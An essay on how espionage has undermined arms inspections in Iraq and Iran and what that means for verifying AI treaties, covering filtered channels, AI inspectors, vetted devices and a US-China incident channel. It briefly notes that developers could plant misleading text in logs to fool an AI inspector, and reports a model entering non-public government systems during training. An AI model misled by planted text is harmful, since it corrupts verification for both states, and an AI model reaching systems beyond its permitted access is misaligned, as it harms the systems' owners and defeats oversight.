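After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check Iraq's compliance on everything except the nuclear programme, which it assigned to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). UNSCOM had no intelligence service of its own, so governments provided experts and information, and the United States also lent it a U-2 reconnaissance plane.

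The inspectors had good reason to want such help, because Iraq hid parts of its weapons programmes and denied having made biological weapons. They traced large imports of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in August, which led Iraq to admit that it had also put the agents into weapons. Coe and Vaynman understate what the inspectors achieved when they say the hidden elements came to light only after the defection.

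UNSCOM suspected that Iraqi security units were moving evidence before its teams arrived. From 1996 its inspectors secretly listened to those units' radio traffic, with equipment and help from several governments. This espionage served UNSCOM's own task, but some of the same units protected Saddam, so their conversations could also help someone trying to kill or overthrow him.

Barton Gellman reported in the *Washington Post* in March 1999 that American intelligence had hidden listening devices in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, and had intercepted Iraqi military communications for about three years without UNSCOM's knowledge. Gellman relied on American officials and classified documents, so his report is much stronger evidence than Iraq's accusations. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, told Swedish radio in 2002 that the United States and other countries had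 tried to use inspections for their own purposes, including finding out where Saddam was.

Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, add that the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the eavesdropping, but it is well established that the United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him while asking him to admit inspectors.

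### How the inspections ended

Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM on 31 October 1998, then relented two weeks later under threat of attack. On 15 December, UNSCOM's new head, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still obstructing inspections. The inspectors left the next day, and the United States and Britain began four days of bombing.

The targets included barracks and offices of the Special Security Organisation and the Special Republican Guard, two organisations that UNSCOM had studied closely because it suspected them of hiding weapons. William Arkin, a military analyst, argued in the *Washington Post* in January 1999 that the target list drew on what the inspectors had learned. The overlap makes this plausible, but the United States also had its own satellites, defectors and intercepts, and no public record shows which source supplied which target.

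Iraq refused to let UNSCOM return. Gellman's reports appeared a few weeks after the bombing, so they can't have caused the breakdown, but they made it much harder for UNSCOM to recover. In December 1999, the Security Council replaced it with a new body whose inspectors worked for the UN instead of being on loan from governments. The new inspectors didn't enter Iraq until November 2002 and left the following March, just before the American-led invasion.

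### What Iraq was hiding

Coe and Vaynman use Iraq as evidence for their theory that states reject inspections when the access needed to detect cheating would make them too vulnerable. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American intelligence had concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that the programmes were continuing. Coe and Vaynman say American intelligence based these conclusions almost entirely on presumption, because there would be little evidence to find if Iraq was good at hiding its programmes.

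One argument is that Iraq kept obstructing inspectors to protect Saddam. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the obstructed visits involved sites such as presidential palaces and the offices of the Special Security Organisation. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but inspecting them could also reveal how Saddam's guards protected him.

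The locations alone don't show why the regime obstructed visits, because the Special Security Organisation both hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. A regime would have obstructed visits there whether it was hiding weapons or feared assassination. The recordings are better evidence because the speakers mention the motive.

Other explanations also have some support:

- **Iraq wanted to hide its programmes.** This was true in the early 1990s and explains much of the early obstruction. It explains less after 1996, though Iraq may still have wanted to protect expertise and records for later use.
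- **Iraq wanted Iran to believe it still had weapons.** Coe and Vaynman reject this and say Koblentz found no evidence for it. But Saddam told an FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had feared Iran more than American punishment, because inspectors would have shown Iran where Iraq was weak. That is close to Coe and Vaynman's own argument, with a different enemy.
- **Iraq expected no reward for complying.** In 1997, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that disarmament alone would not be enough for the United States to support lifting sanctions. The following year, Congress made it American policy to support Saddam's removal.
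- **Iraq could not prove its case.** It had destroyed many weapons secretly in 1991 without keeping proper records. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group managed to establish the truth at modest cost. However, it did so in an occupied country, with Saddam and many of his officials in custody, which no government would accept as the price of an agreement.

Fear for the regime's safety was probably a real motive, and American leaders underestimated it. Coe and Vaynman overstate its importance when they say that without it Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections, and that the 2003 war would not have happened. Even if the inspectors had been perfectly discreet, the sanctions would have remained and the American government would still have wanted Saddam gone.

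The American accusation against Iraq was only partly a false alarm. Iraq no longer had the forbidden weapons, so the accusation was wrong on the most important point, but Iraq had repeatedly broken its obligation to admit inspectors. A developer that had stopped a forbidden training run could end up in the same position if it had deleted the logs and was refusing visitors for fear of theft.

### Iran's nuclear archive

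In January 2018, agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, broke into a warehouse in Tehran and removed about half a tonne of material on Iran's past work on nuclear weapons. Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, announced this in April and said the haul contained 55,000 pages and 55,000 files on discs. Iran called the documents fake, but in 2021 its outgoing president, Hassan Rouhani, said Israel had stolen secrets and taken them to Donald Trump.

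Israel first used the archive to attack the 2015 deal under which Iran limited its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. Trump withdrew the United States from it eight days after Netanyahu's presentation. He had opposed the deal for years, so the archive probably helped him justify withdrawing more than it influenced his decision. Most of the documents described a weapons project that Iran had halted in 2003. They showed that Iran had lied about its past, but not that it was exceeding the deal's limits.

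The archive also helped the IAEA. Israel shared the documents with the agency, and Netanyahu publicly identified another warehouse, at Turquzabad near Tehran. The IAEA took samples there in 2019 and found uranium particles that Iran could not credibly explain. In 2020 it asked to visit two more sites. Iran refused for months, objecting that the IAEA was relying on claims from a hostile intelligence service. After the agency's board passed a resolution, Iran let inspectors in, and they found uranium particles at both sites.

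Inspectors used the stolen papers to decide where to look but got their proof from samples they collected themselves, so other states did not have to trust Israel. This is the strongest case for saying that a theft can serve verification, although this one mostly exposed violations more than 15 years old.

It also mattered that the thief was Israel. Most experts believe it has had nuclear weapons since the late 1960s, so Iran's old designs would have added little to its arsenal. But the archive also contained information with other uses, such as scientists' names. In his presentation, Netanyahu told the audience to remember the name of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the weapons project. Fakhrizadeh was shot dead in November 2020, and Iran blamed Israel. The archive did not expose him, since the UN had listed him for sanctions in 2007, but other scientists could reasonably fear that being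 named in a stolen file might make them targets.

### Iran and the IAEA since June 2025

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board declared that Iran had broken its obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in. Chronicle.lu's *Iran enacts law suspending cooperation with UN nuclear watchdog* (2025) reports that Iran accused the IAEA of providing a justification for the attacks. The vote may have made the bombing easier to justify, but it probably did not prompt it, because an air campaign of that size takes much longer than a day to prepare.

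Iran's parliament then passed a law suspending cooperation because the agency "plays a role in preparing for war and aggression", as quoted in JURIST's *Iran to cooperate with UN nuclear watchdog despite security concerns*. Stimson Center's *Iran begins nuclear standoff by suspending cooperation with IAEA* says the law bans new cameras, access for inspectors and reporting. Iran did not leave the treaty. Its foreign minister said cooperation would continue through the Supreme National Security Council, according to The Irish Times' *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister* (2025).

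Iranian officials have made several accusations, which differ in how serious and how credible they are:

- **The IAEA's director gave Israel scientists' names.** An adviser to the speaker of parliament made this charge against Rafael Grossi and also accused inspectors of spying, as Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025) reports. Iran has not publicly proved it.
- **Inspectors carried spying devices.** Okaz quotes an Iranian politician who said that Iran had found suspicious chips in inspectors' shoes. Nobody outside Iran has confirmed this.
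- **Israel received Iran's confidential letters to the IAEA.** Iranian sources said that stolen Israeli documents showed this, according to Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*. Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025) saw no concrete evidence in the first batch, though an Israeli newspaper is hardly a neutral judge.
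- **Israel spied on the IAEA.** Iran's intelligence minister alleged this later, as Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog* reports. If it is true, the agency may have been a victim of espionage and not an accomplice.

Iran has spied on the IAEA too. The agency said in a May 2025 report that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed its confidential documents, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). A state that knows what inspectors suspect can prepare for their questions. Iran also claims to have taken nuclear documents from Israel. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, has lent this claim some support by saying that the documents seem to concern the Soreq research centre (The New Arab's *Information obtained by Iran 'seem to refer' to Israeli nuclear research site*).

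Iran's most persuasive complaint is that the United States would inevitably learn what inspectors found, because it sits on the IAEA's board, and that nothing guaranteed it would not use the information for further attacks. Iran made this complaint in a November 2026 statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. It does not depend on secret collusion, since the agency does share inspectors' findings with its board members. Coe and Vaynman had discussed the danger years earlier, when they argued that the 2015 deal left military bases out of its regular monitoring because access could have yielded targets for a later war.

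Nobody has shown that inspectors' findings guided the 2025 bombing. Western governments and Iranian exiles had publicly identified the main enrichment plants, at Natanz and Fordow, long before. But inspection reports could still have helped planners decide which halls mattered most and estimate how much uranium the plants held.

### The position in late 2026

The IAEA said its inspectors stayed in Iran throughout the war of June 2025 and had checked the country's stock of highly enriched uranium a few days before the fighting began. They have not been able to check it since, although the IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material. The stock was 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

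In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections, but Iran abandoned the arrangement that November, after UN sanctions returned. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) says that nuclear facilities were among the places hit, while The Jerusalem Post reports no major strikes on them since June 2025. Both reports can be true if the damage in 2026 was small.

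A US-Iranian memorandum in June 2026 briefly raised hopes that inspections would resume. Grossi said they would go ahead (Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026), but Iran said they would have to wait for a final deal (WNYC's *U.N. nuclear chief says inspectors will visit Iran*). By mid-November there was no deal, and inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the previous quarter.

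The United States also began offering up to $20 million, and help with relocation, for information on Iran's nuclear facilities, equipment and staff, according to Gulf News' *US announces $20 million reward for intel on Iran's nuclear programme* (2026). The headline of *‘Recruiting accomplices for crime’* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, shows how Tehran took the offer. Iran wrote to the IAEA about it and stressed that the agency must keep its information confidential. The offer may produce useful tips about the missing uranium, but it also gives Iran a reason to suspect that anyone who talks to an inspector hopes to be paid by Washington.

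Iran's motives are as hard to separate as Iraq's were. A government would refuse to say where its uranium was if it feared more bombing or if it wanted to keep the option of building a weapon. Newsday reports that the IAEA does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether it contains nuclear material. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day the bombing started in June 2025. If Iran believes the US Air Force would learn the plant's location from an inspection, it has a reason to refuse one even if the plant is empty.

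### What the cases suggest about AI

In several of these cases, the observed state was weaker than it wanted others to think. Khrushchev had fewer bombers and missiles than he implied, and Saddam no longer had his weapons. Democracies have also worried about exposing weakness. Coe and Vaynman describe how Britain resisted inspections in the early 1930s partly because they would have revealed what the minister in charge of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard" and made France doubt Britain's promise of protection. A state that refuses to open its AI developers to inspection might similarly be hiding unreliable chips, poor security or disappointing models.

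The observers also gave others reason to be suspicious. The United States used U-2 photographs to plan for war and UNSCOM's cameras to eavesdrop. China can cite both if an American negotiator promises that inspectors will check only for compliance.

These few cases cannot show how often espionage ruins an agreement. They are well known because monitoring and spying came into conflict, and cases in which nothing went wrong attract less attention. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. Under one of them, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) stationed inspectors outside each other's missile plants for 13 years while continuing to spy on each other.

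Copying an AI model's weights gives a rival the model itself, whereas photographing a missile silo does not give it a missile. The Soviet Union had detailed stolen designs for an atomic bomb, but it still had to build reactors and produce plutonium before it could test one in 1949. A state with enough suitable chips could start using a stolen AI model almost immediately.

Stolen weights also harm their owner immediately, although the owner can later make them less valuable by releasing a better model. A list of targets does damage only if somebody later attacks, and until then the threatened state can move missiles, strengthen its defences or negotiate.

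Data centres can be bombed, so AI monitoring would carry the risk of attack that accompanied past arms inspections, as well as the new risk of theft. This is a particular problem for MAIM, under which states would threaten sabotage to obtain inspections of each other's AI projects. Iran now cites the threat of attack as its reason for keeping inspectors out. But it accepted them under the 2015 deal, when the United States and Israel had threatened to bomb its nuclear sites but had not yet done so, and when it could expect sanctions relief in return.

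## Ways to separate monitoring from theft

Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein and Iran's leaders all worried that inspectors might take away more than evidence of compliance. Any proposal for monitoring AI developers will raise the same worry, so it helps to ask whether the observed party could tell that the observer took nothing else. That party would be more reassured by a camera that can't see a model than by an official who has promised not to look at one.

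### The law of peacetime espionage

International law does little to help separate monitoring from theft, because it barely regulates espionage in peacetime. No general treaty permits or forbids it. States jail foreign spies under their own criminal laws and send their own spies abroad.

Some methods are illegal whatever their purpose. For example, the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects embassies and their archives, but not an AI developer's servers. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by legal experts of how existing law applies to cyber operations, concludes that peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself break international law, though the method a state uses might.

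Governments disagree about whether an ordinary break-in violates international law. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that he saw no specific rule against cyber operations that fall short of unlawful intervention, which means coercing another state. France said in 2019 that merely penetrating French systems could violate its sovereignty. Neither position separates monitoring from theft, because an implant at a Paris AI developer could be illegal under the French position even if it read only the list of computing jobs, and would probably be legal under the British one even if it copied the weights.

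In a 2003 law review article, the lawyer Christopher Baker defended the law's tolerance of spying on the grounds that spying helps states cooperate. States gain from cooperating but fear that others will cheat, and the checks written into a treaty rarely remove that fear. Spying gives them another way to find out whether their partners are complying, so they can sign agreements they would otherwise refuse.

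This is a good argument for tolerating spies who collect compliance evidence, but it doesn't extend to spies who copy a training method. A rule that tolerated only the first kind would also be hard to apply, because the observed state would have to work out each spy's purpose.

### The 2015 pledge on trade secrets

The United States and China have tried to distinguish between kinds of espionage by their purpose. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" intended to give companies a competitive advantage. The pledge covered trade secrets and other confidential business information but not ordinary espionage, which made it easier to agree to.

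The evidence on compliance is mixed. The security company CrowdStrike said it had blocked Chinese intrusions at seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the announcement, the first just a day later. In June 2016, another security company, FireEye, reported a sharp fall in successful intrusions by Chinese groups, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye pointed to other possible causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military and the American charges against Chinese officers in 2014.

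In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China had gone well beyond the pledge's limits. A month later, US prosecutors charged two men with stealing technology companies' data for years in association with China's Ministry of State Security. The pledge probably reinforced a decline in intrusions that was already under way, but the decline did not last. FireEye could count only the intrusions it knew about, so part of the decline may have come from hackers hiding better.

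Applied to AI developers, the pledge has large gaps.

| Act | Does the 2015 pledge forbid it? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese agency hacks an American developer and gives the weights to a Chinese company | Yes |
| The agency keeps the weights for military use | Probably not |
| The agency gives the weights to a military contractor, which also uses them in a commercial product | Unclear |
| The agency bribes an engineer to carry the weights out on a drive | Probably not, since the theft is not "cyber-enabled" |
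| The agency hacks the developer to check a declared training run | No |

The same model file can be used to write military software and to answer a bank's customers. Governments also have security reasons to want a private company's model, especially one that can find flaws in other countries' networks. A state that stole such a model could truthfully say it had acted for national security, even if its companies later benefited. The developer would see the same transfer whether the motive was security or commercial gain.

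A new pledge could restrict what states take, whatever their purpose, for example by banning all copying of model weights. A developer can't observe motives, but it could check for violations of this rule by looking for a terabyte of data leaving its network. The rule would still do little to protect algorithmic secrets. Under an agreement that limited what models can do, it would also deprive monitors of some of their best evidence.

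### Intelligence services in MIRI's draft treaty

A treaty could instead give intelligence services an official role. In November 2025, MIRI published a full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require monitoring of those above 10^22, and prohibit research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable. Governments would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and a new Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring.

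The United States and China would each run their own verification effort, built on their existing intelligence services. The technical body would send both governments everything it received or produced, unfiltered. Scher and colleagues expect each government to insist on its own analysis.

These efforts would matter even more because the draft requires a consensus of the Executive Council for each challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory, and the other would then have to rely on its spies.

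Every party would promise not to interfere with the others' "national technical means" or deliberately conceal anything from them. The draft borrows this language from the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The draft does not define the term, but the commentary describes satellite imagery, signals collection and other remote sensing. A break-in is not remote sensing, although a government might argue that it is a form of signals collection. Parties would also have to respect "generally recognized principles of international law", so Britain and France would still disagree over intrusions if they joined the treaty.

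If the parties did agree that the promise covered hacking, a developer that repaired the flaw a foreign service was using would be interfering with monitoring, and one that encrypted its files might be guilty of concealment. It is hard to imagine a government accepting this, because criminals could use the same flaw, and the developer would have to leave the intruder in place without knowing whether it was also copying the model.

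The United States and the Soviet Union had a milder version of this problem with missile tests. The United States intercepted the radio data that Soviet test missiles sent back, and complained when the Soviet Union encrypted much of it. The START I treaty of 1991 largely banned such encryption and required the two sides to exchange recordings of the data. An AI treaty could apply the same rules to one agreed record, such as the list of large computing jobs, and leave developers free to defend everything else.

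The draft is more open to human sources. It forbids retaliation against anyone who, in good faith, gives "the coalition or a Party" credible information about a violation. An American engineer could apparently report a forbidden training run directly to Beijing and claim protection. This goes further than the protected channel for whistleblowers discussed earlier. The protection would not cover an agent who handed over weights, or one who sent routine reports about a compliant developer. Scher and colleagues leave out payments to whistleblowers, noting that people may see them as bribing citizens to betray their countries. An intelligence service could still recruit an engineer, wait for a violation and call the report whistleblowing.

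The draft also permits sabotage as a last resort against a project to build superintelligence, provided the attacker publishes its reasons as soon as security allows. An intelligence service preparing such an attack would need access in advance. If a developer discovered that access before any attack, no published statement would explain it.

Models would have fairly strong protection under the draft, since no government could use a model it had not trained unless the owner gave permission. Hardware would have much less protection, because American and Chinese agencies would both receive a register of chip locations, updated at least every 90 days, that could double as a list of targets. Stolen training methods, however, would be worth less than they are today, because a state that complied with the agreement could not use them in a large training run.

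### Guarding the model and showing the hardware

Selective security, discussed earlier as a way to make MAIM safer, means protecting weights and research as strictly as possible while leaving chips, power supplies and declared training runs open to view. This works well for separating monitoring from theft, because no photograph, chip count or meter reading contains a model. The observed state also knows in advance roughly what information it will reveal, though that information would help an attacker too.

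It leaves several things unverified, including what the chips at a known site are doing. A site with 20,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10^14 operations a second, can perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. If the developer declares a training run of 5 × 10^24 operations and says the remaining chips were serving customers, only its claim accounts for the other 1.5 × 10^25 or so, which is enough for a training run above a ceiling of 10^25.

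Scher and colleagues point out that, with the training methods of 2025, chips need much faster connections to train a model than to run one. A treaty could therefore require slow cables in halls that only run models for customers, and an inspector could check the cables without reading any code. This would stop working if developers learned to train efficiently over slow connections, which is one reason the draft would restrict research on distributed training.

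Espionage could also miss small sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. They calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10^24 operations, the draft treaty's ceiling. At that rate, 1,000 chips would take about 12 days and 100 would take about four months. A state could therefore break the treaty at a site that its rival might never find.

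The gap would widen as methods improved, because training would need less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years, a run that once needed 10^24 operations would need fewer than 4 × 10^22, and a hidden site could be 27 times smaller. Under selective security, developers would keep the research behind this progress among their most closely guarded secrets. Outsiders would also learn nothing about how developers were using AI agents in research or what managers intended.

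### Filterability

Closing those gaps means giving a person or a tool closer access to the model. Daley argues that any such method should have "filterability", meaning that the answer about compliance can be separated from everything else the monitor might learn, and that the inspected party can confirm this for itself by checking what the monitor collected, kept and passed on.

Filtering is hard because answers that are harmless on their own can reveal a lot together. Suppose a device answers only whether a training run exceeded a given size. One answer reveals little, but a monitor who can choose a new size each time can use ten answers to narrow the run's size to about a thousandth of the original range. A daily answer on whether any large run is under way would reveal the developer's training schedule. Designers therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often anyone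 can ask them.

The tests Daley recommends would include repeated questions, and answers combined with other data such as satellite images and job advertisements. He reports that recent research on minimal disclosure has measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. Nobody has shown that the method would work across a whole agreement while a state's intelligence service tried to defeat it.

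Nuclear experts have worked on a similar problem. In the late 1990s, American, Russian and IAEA specialists developed equipment to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the weapon's design. A computer behind a barrier compared its measurements with agreed limits and lit a green or red lamp. No treaty has used the system. One difficulty was that the plutonium's owner had to trust that the equipment would not leak the design, while the inspector had to trust that the owner had not rigged the lamp.

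### AI inspectors and joint data centres

An AI system could serve as the computer behind the barrier. It could read a developer's logs, code and research notes, report whether they showed a violation, and then be erased. A human inspector would still remember any clever training method they had seen, even if they sincerely promised not to repeat it.

Such an inspector would need somewhere to work. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both states have checked and that runs confidential computations for them. Baker and colleagues describe similar but smaller "trusted clusters". A simplified version could work as follows:

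1. A device at the developer's site records a checksum for each piece of computing work.
2. The developer declares what each piece was for.
3. The joint centre picks some pieces at random, and the developer sends it the code and data for those.
4. The centre repeats the work, confirms that it matches the checksum, and has the AI inspector judge whether the rules allowed it.
5. Only the verdict leaves the building.

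Random checks can be effective. If a developer falsely described 10% of the pieces of work, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them 99.5% of the time. But checking a piece by repeating it works only if honest work gives the same result each time, and large AI workloads often don't. Detecting code and data built to fool a partial repeat is also an unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

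Protecting the centre would also be a problem, because it would hold both countries' most valuable secrets in one building. To repeat a piece of training, it needs a saved copy of the model from that stage, including the weights. The observed party's confidence that only a verdict left the building would depend on how well both sides had checked the walls, wiring and chips.

The AI inspector would be another source of doubt. Each side might suspect the other of training it to overlook certain violations, and a developer could plant text in its own logs to mislead the inspector. Even without tampering, an inspector that wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate work would produce about ten false accusations in every thousand checks of such work. Someone would then have to look at the evidence to clear the developer, which would expose the secrets that reporting only a verdict was supposed to protect.

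For now, an AI inspector seems more useful for sorting records inside a developer's premises, with people from both sides reviewing anything it flags. This gives up some confidentiality, but a single wrong answer would be less likely to end the agreement.

### Devices both sides have vetted

Both states would need to vet Baker and colleagues' network taps and power sensors, since each would fear that the other had hidden something in them. Random selection could help. For example, the states could build ten identical devices, take apart three chosen at random and install some of the rest. If one side had tampered with five of the ten, this would expose the tampering about 92% of the time. It would not help if the flaw was in the shared design, because every copy would have it and engineers might mistake it for an ordinary component.

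Simple devices are easier to vet. Under the 1987 missile treaty, inspectors outside a missile plant could weigh vehicles leaving it and x-ray some of them, but could not enter. Similarly, a power meter could be placed on the cable outside a data centre. A device that reads the traffic between chips can reveal much more about compliance, but it also handles the data a thief would want.

Most of the stronger devices are years away. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that secure monitoring features for chips would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions could be possible in months. More than a year after that estimate, they knew of no significant progress.

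### Inspectors from a third party

An international body could receive each country's secrets and tell its rivals only whether its declarations were consistent. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that nuclear inspectors use. One was a confidential inventory of the chips, memory and networking equipment at each data centre, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that states give the IAEA. Krawec rated its present feasibility as low because no central body exists to require or receive the inventories.

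Krawec was more optimistic about a public database of news reports, patents, research papers and shipping records. Independent researchers could build one without any government's consent, and it would contain nothing secret. It could draw attention to a surprising chip purchase, but it would probably miss anything a careful violator kept out of the public record.

A third party reassures the observed state only if it filters what it learns. UNSCOM relied on experts and equipment lent by governments with their own interests. MIRI's proposed technical body would share everything with the two states that have the most reason to spy on each other, so its confidentiality rules would mainly protect their information from everyone else. A stricter body would keep the raw records to itself and publish only its conclusions, but both governments would have to trust it. A single archive of both countries'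 declarations would also be a valuable target for hackers.

| Method | What the rival receives | How the observed party could check | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered data channel | Answers to agreed questions | Audit every outgoing answer | Tests on six narrow tasks |
| AI inspector | A verdict | Inspect the hardware and watch all its connections | No agreed inspector or joint data centre |
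| Vetted devices | Measurements or a result | Take apart random copies | Simple meters exist, stronger devices need years |
| Third-party inspectors | A report | Accompany the inspectors and review their notes | Nuclear precedents, but no AI inspectorate |

### Why states would still spy

A state that had installed all four would still have reasons to spy. A device can monitor only the chips it is attached to, so a state planning to cheat would use chips somewhere else, and its rival would want to find out where. The rival would also want to know whether anyone had learned to fool the devices, and anyone who had would probably keep that secret.

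For this reason, Scher and colleagues regard separate national efforts as a useful backup. Daley adds that rules for the agreed channels cannot limit what an intelligence service infers from other sources. An honest declaration could even help the service steal the newest model by showing which site has it.

Good substitutes would still change what spies needed to do. If an agreed device already reported a developer's computing jobs, an intelligence service would have less reason to break into that developer's network and more reason to look for undeclared buildings, unusual power lines and diverted chips. Finding those rarely requires access to a model.

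An intruder inside a declared developer would therefore look more like a thief. In the earlier example, state A thought there was a 30% chance that such an intruder was stealing. If agreed monitoring removed two thirds of the intrusions meant to check compliance and none of the thefts, the chance that a discovered intruder was a thief would rise to about 56%. A would find fewer intruders and would more often be right to suspect them of theft. But the remaining monitors would be more likely to provoke retaliation, so a state with honest intentions would have good reason to stay out.

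The two governments could list systems that neither may enter, such as those that hold weights and research, in return for agreed monitoring of the chips. Neither could be sure that the other was obeying, but a developer that found an intruder in a listed system would not need to establish whether the purpose was monitoring or theft. The rule would work best for storage that isn't needed for monitoring. Where one machine holds both job lists and passwords to the model, developers would have to separate them before the rule could work well.

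### The US–China incident channel

A state that finds an intruder also needs somewhere to take the complaint. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for incidents, according to nearly identical government announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Washington had kept chip export controls out of its proposal. Before the Shenzhen summit in November, Bessent said the two sides would also share methods for testing models, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

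Bessent described the channel as a way for either government to quickly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In September, Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. On 17 November, EconoTimes found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

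The channel seems well suited to accidents. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during training and evaluation in June 2026. If a model did the same to a Chinese ministry, Washington could immediately report the intrusion and the model's route, and Chinese investigators could check the account against their logs. They would be more likely to believe a warning that arrived before they found the intrusion than an explanation afterwards.

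A discovered spy is harder to handle this way. The public statements don't rule out using the channel to ask about an implant, but a thief and a monitor would both deny planting it or call it monitoring. An answer would be useful only if the other side could check part of it, such as a complete list of the files the intruder had opened. An intelligence service would be reluctant to provide that list because it could reveal how the service works.

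The other government might not answer a hotline call. Weisiger (2024) observes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that the more the United States stresses the importance of a hotline, the more China can show resolve by ignoring it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces during crises. The memorandum could help if an intrusion raised fears of a military attack, but it is less suited to a dispute about a private company's files.

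Arms control offers a better model for such disputes. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission, where they could raise suspicions about missile limits in private. The Soviet Union complained there that shelters over American missile silos blocked the view of its satellites. The United States said the shelters protected construction work from the weather, but eventually made them smaller without the Soviet Union having to prove a violation.

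MIRI's draft includes a faster procedure for concerns of this kind. The accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. A US–China version could cover discovered intrusions as well as suspected violations, and specify in advance what each side would disclose. The target might share the implant and the times it was active, while the other government might name the records it had wanted and propose a way to get them that both sides could accept. A government that was stealing could also take part, but it would have to name records that matched what the intruder had opened, and it would then have less excuse for another intrusion.
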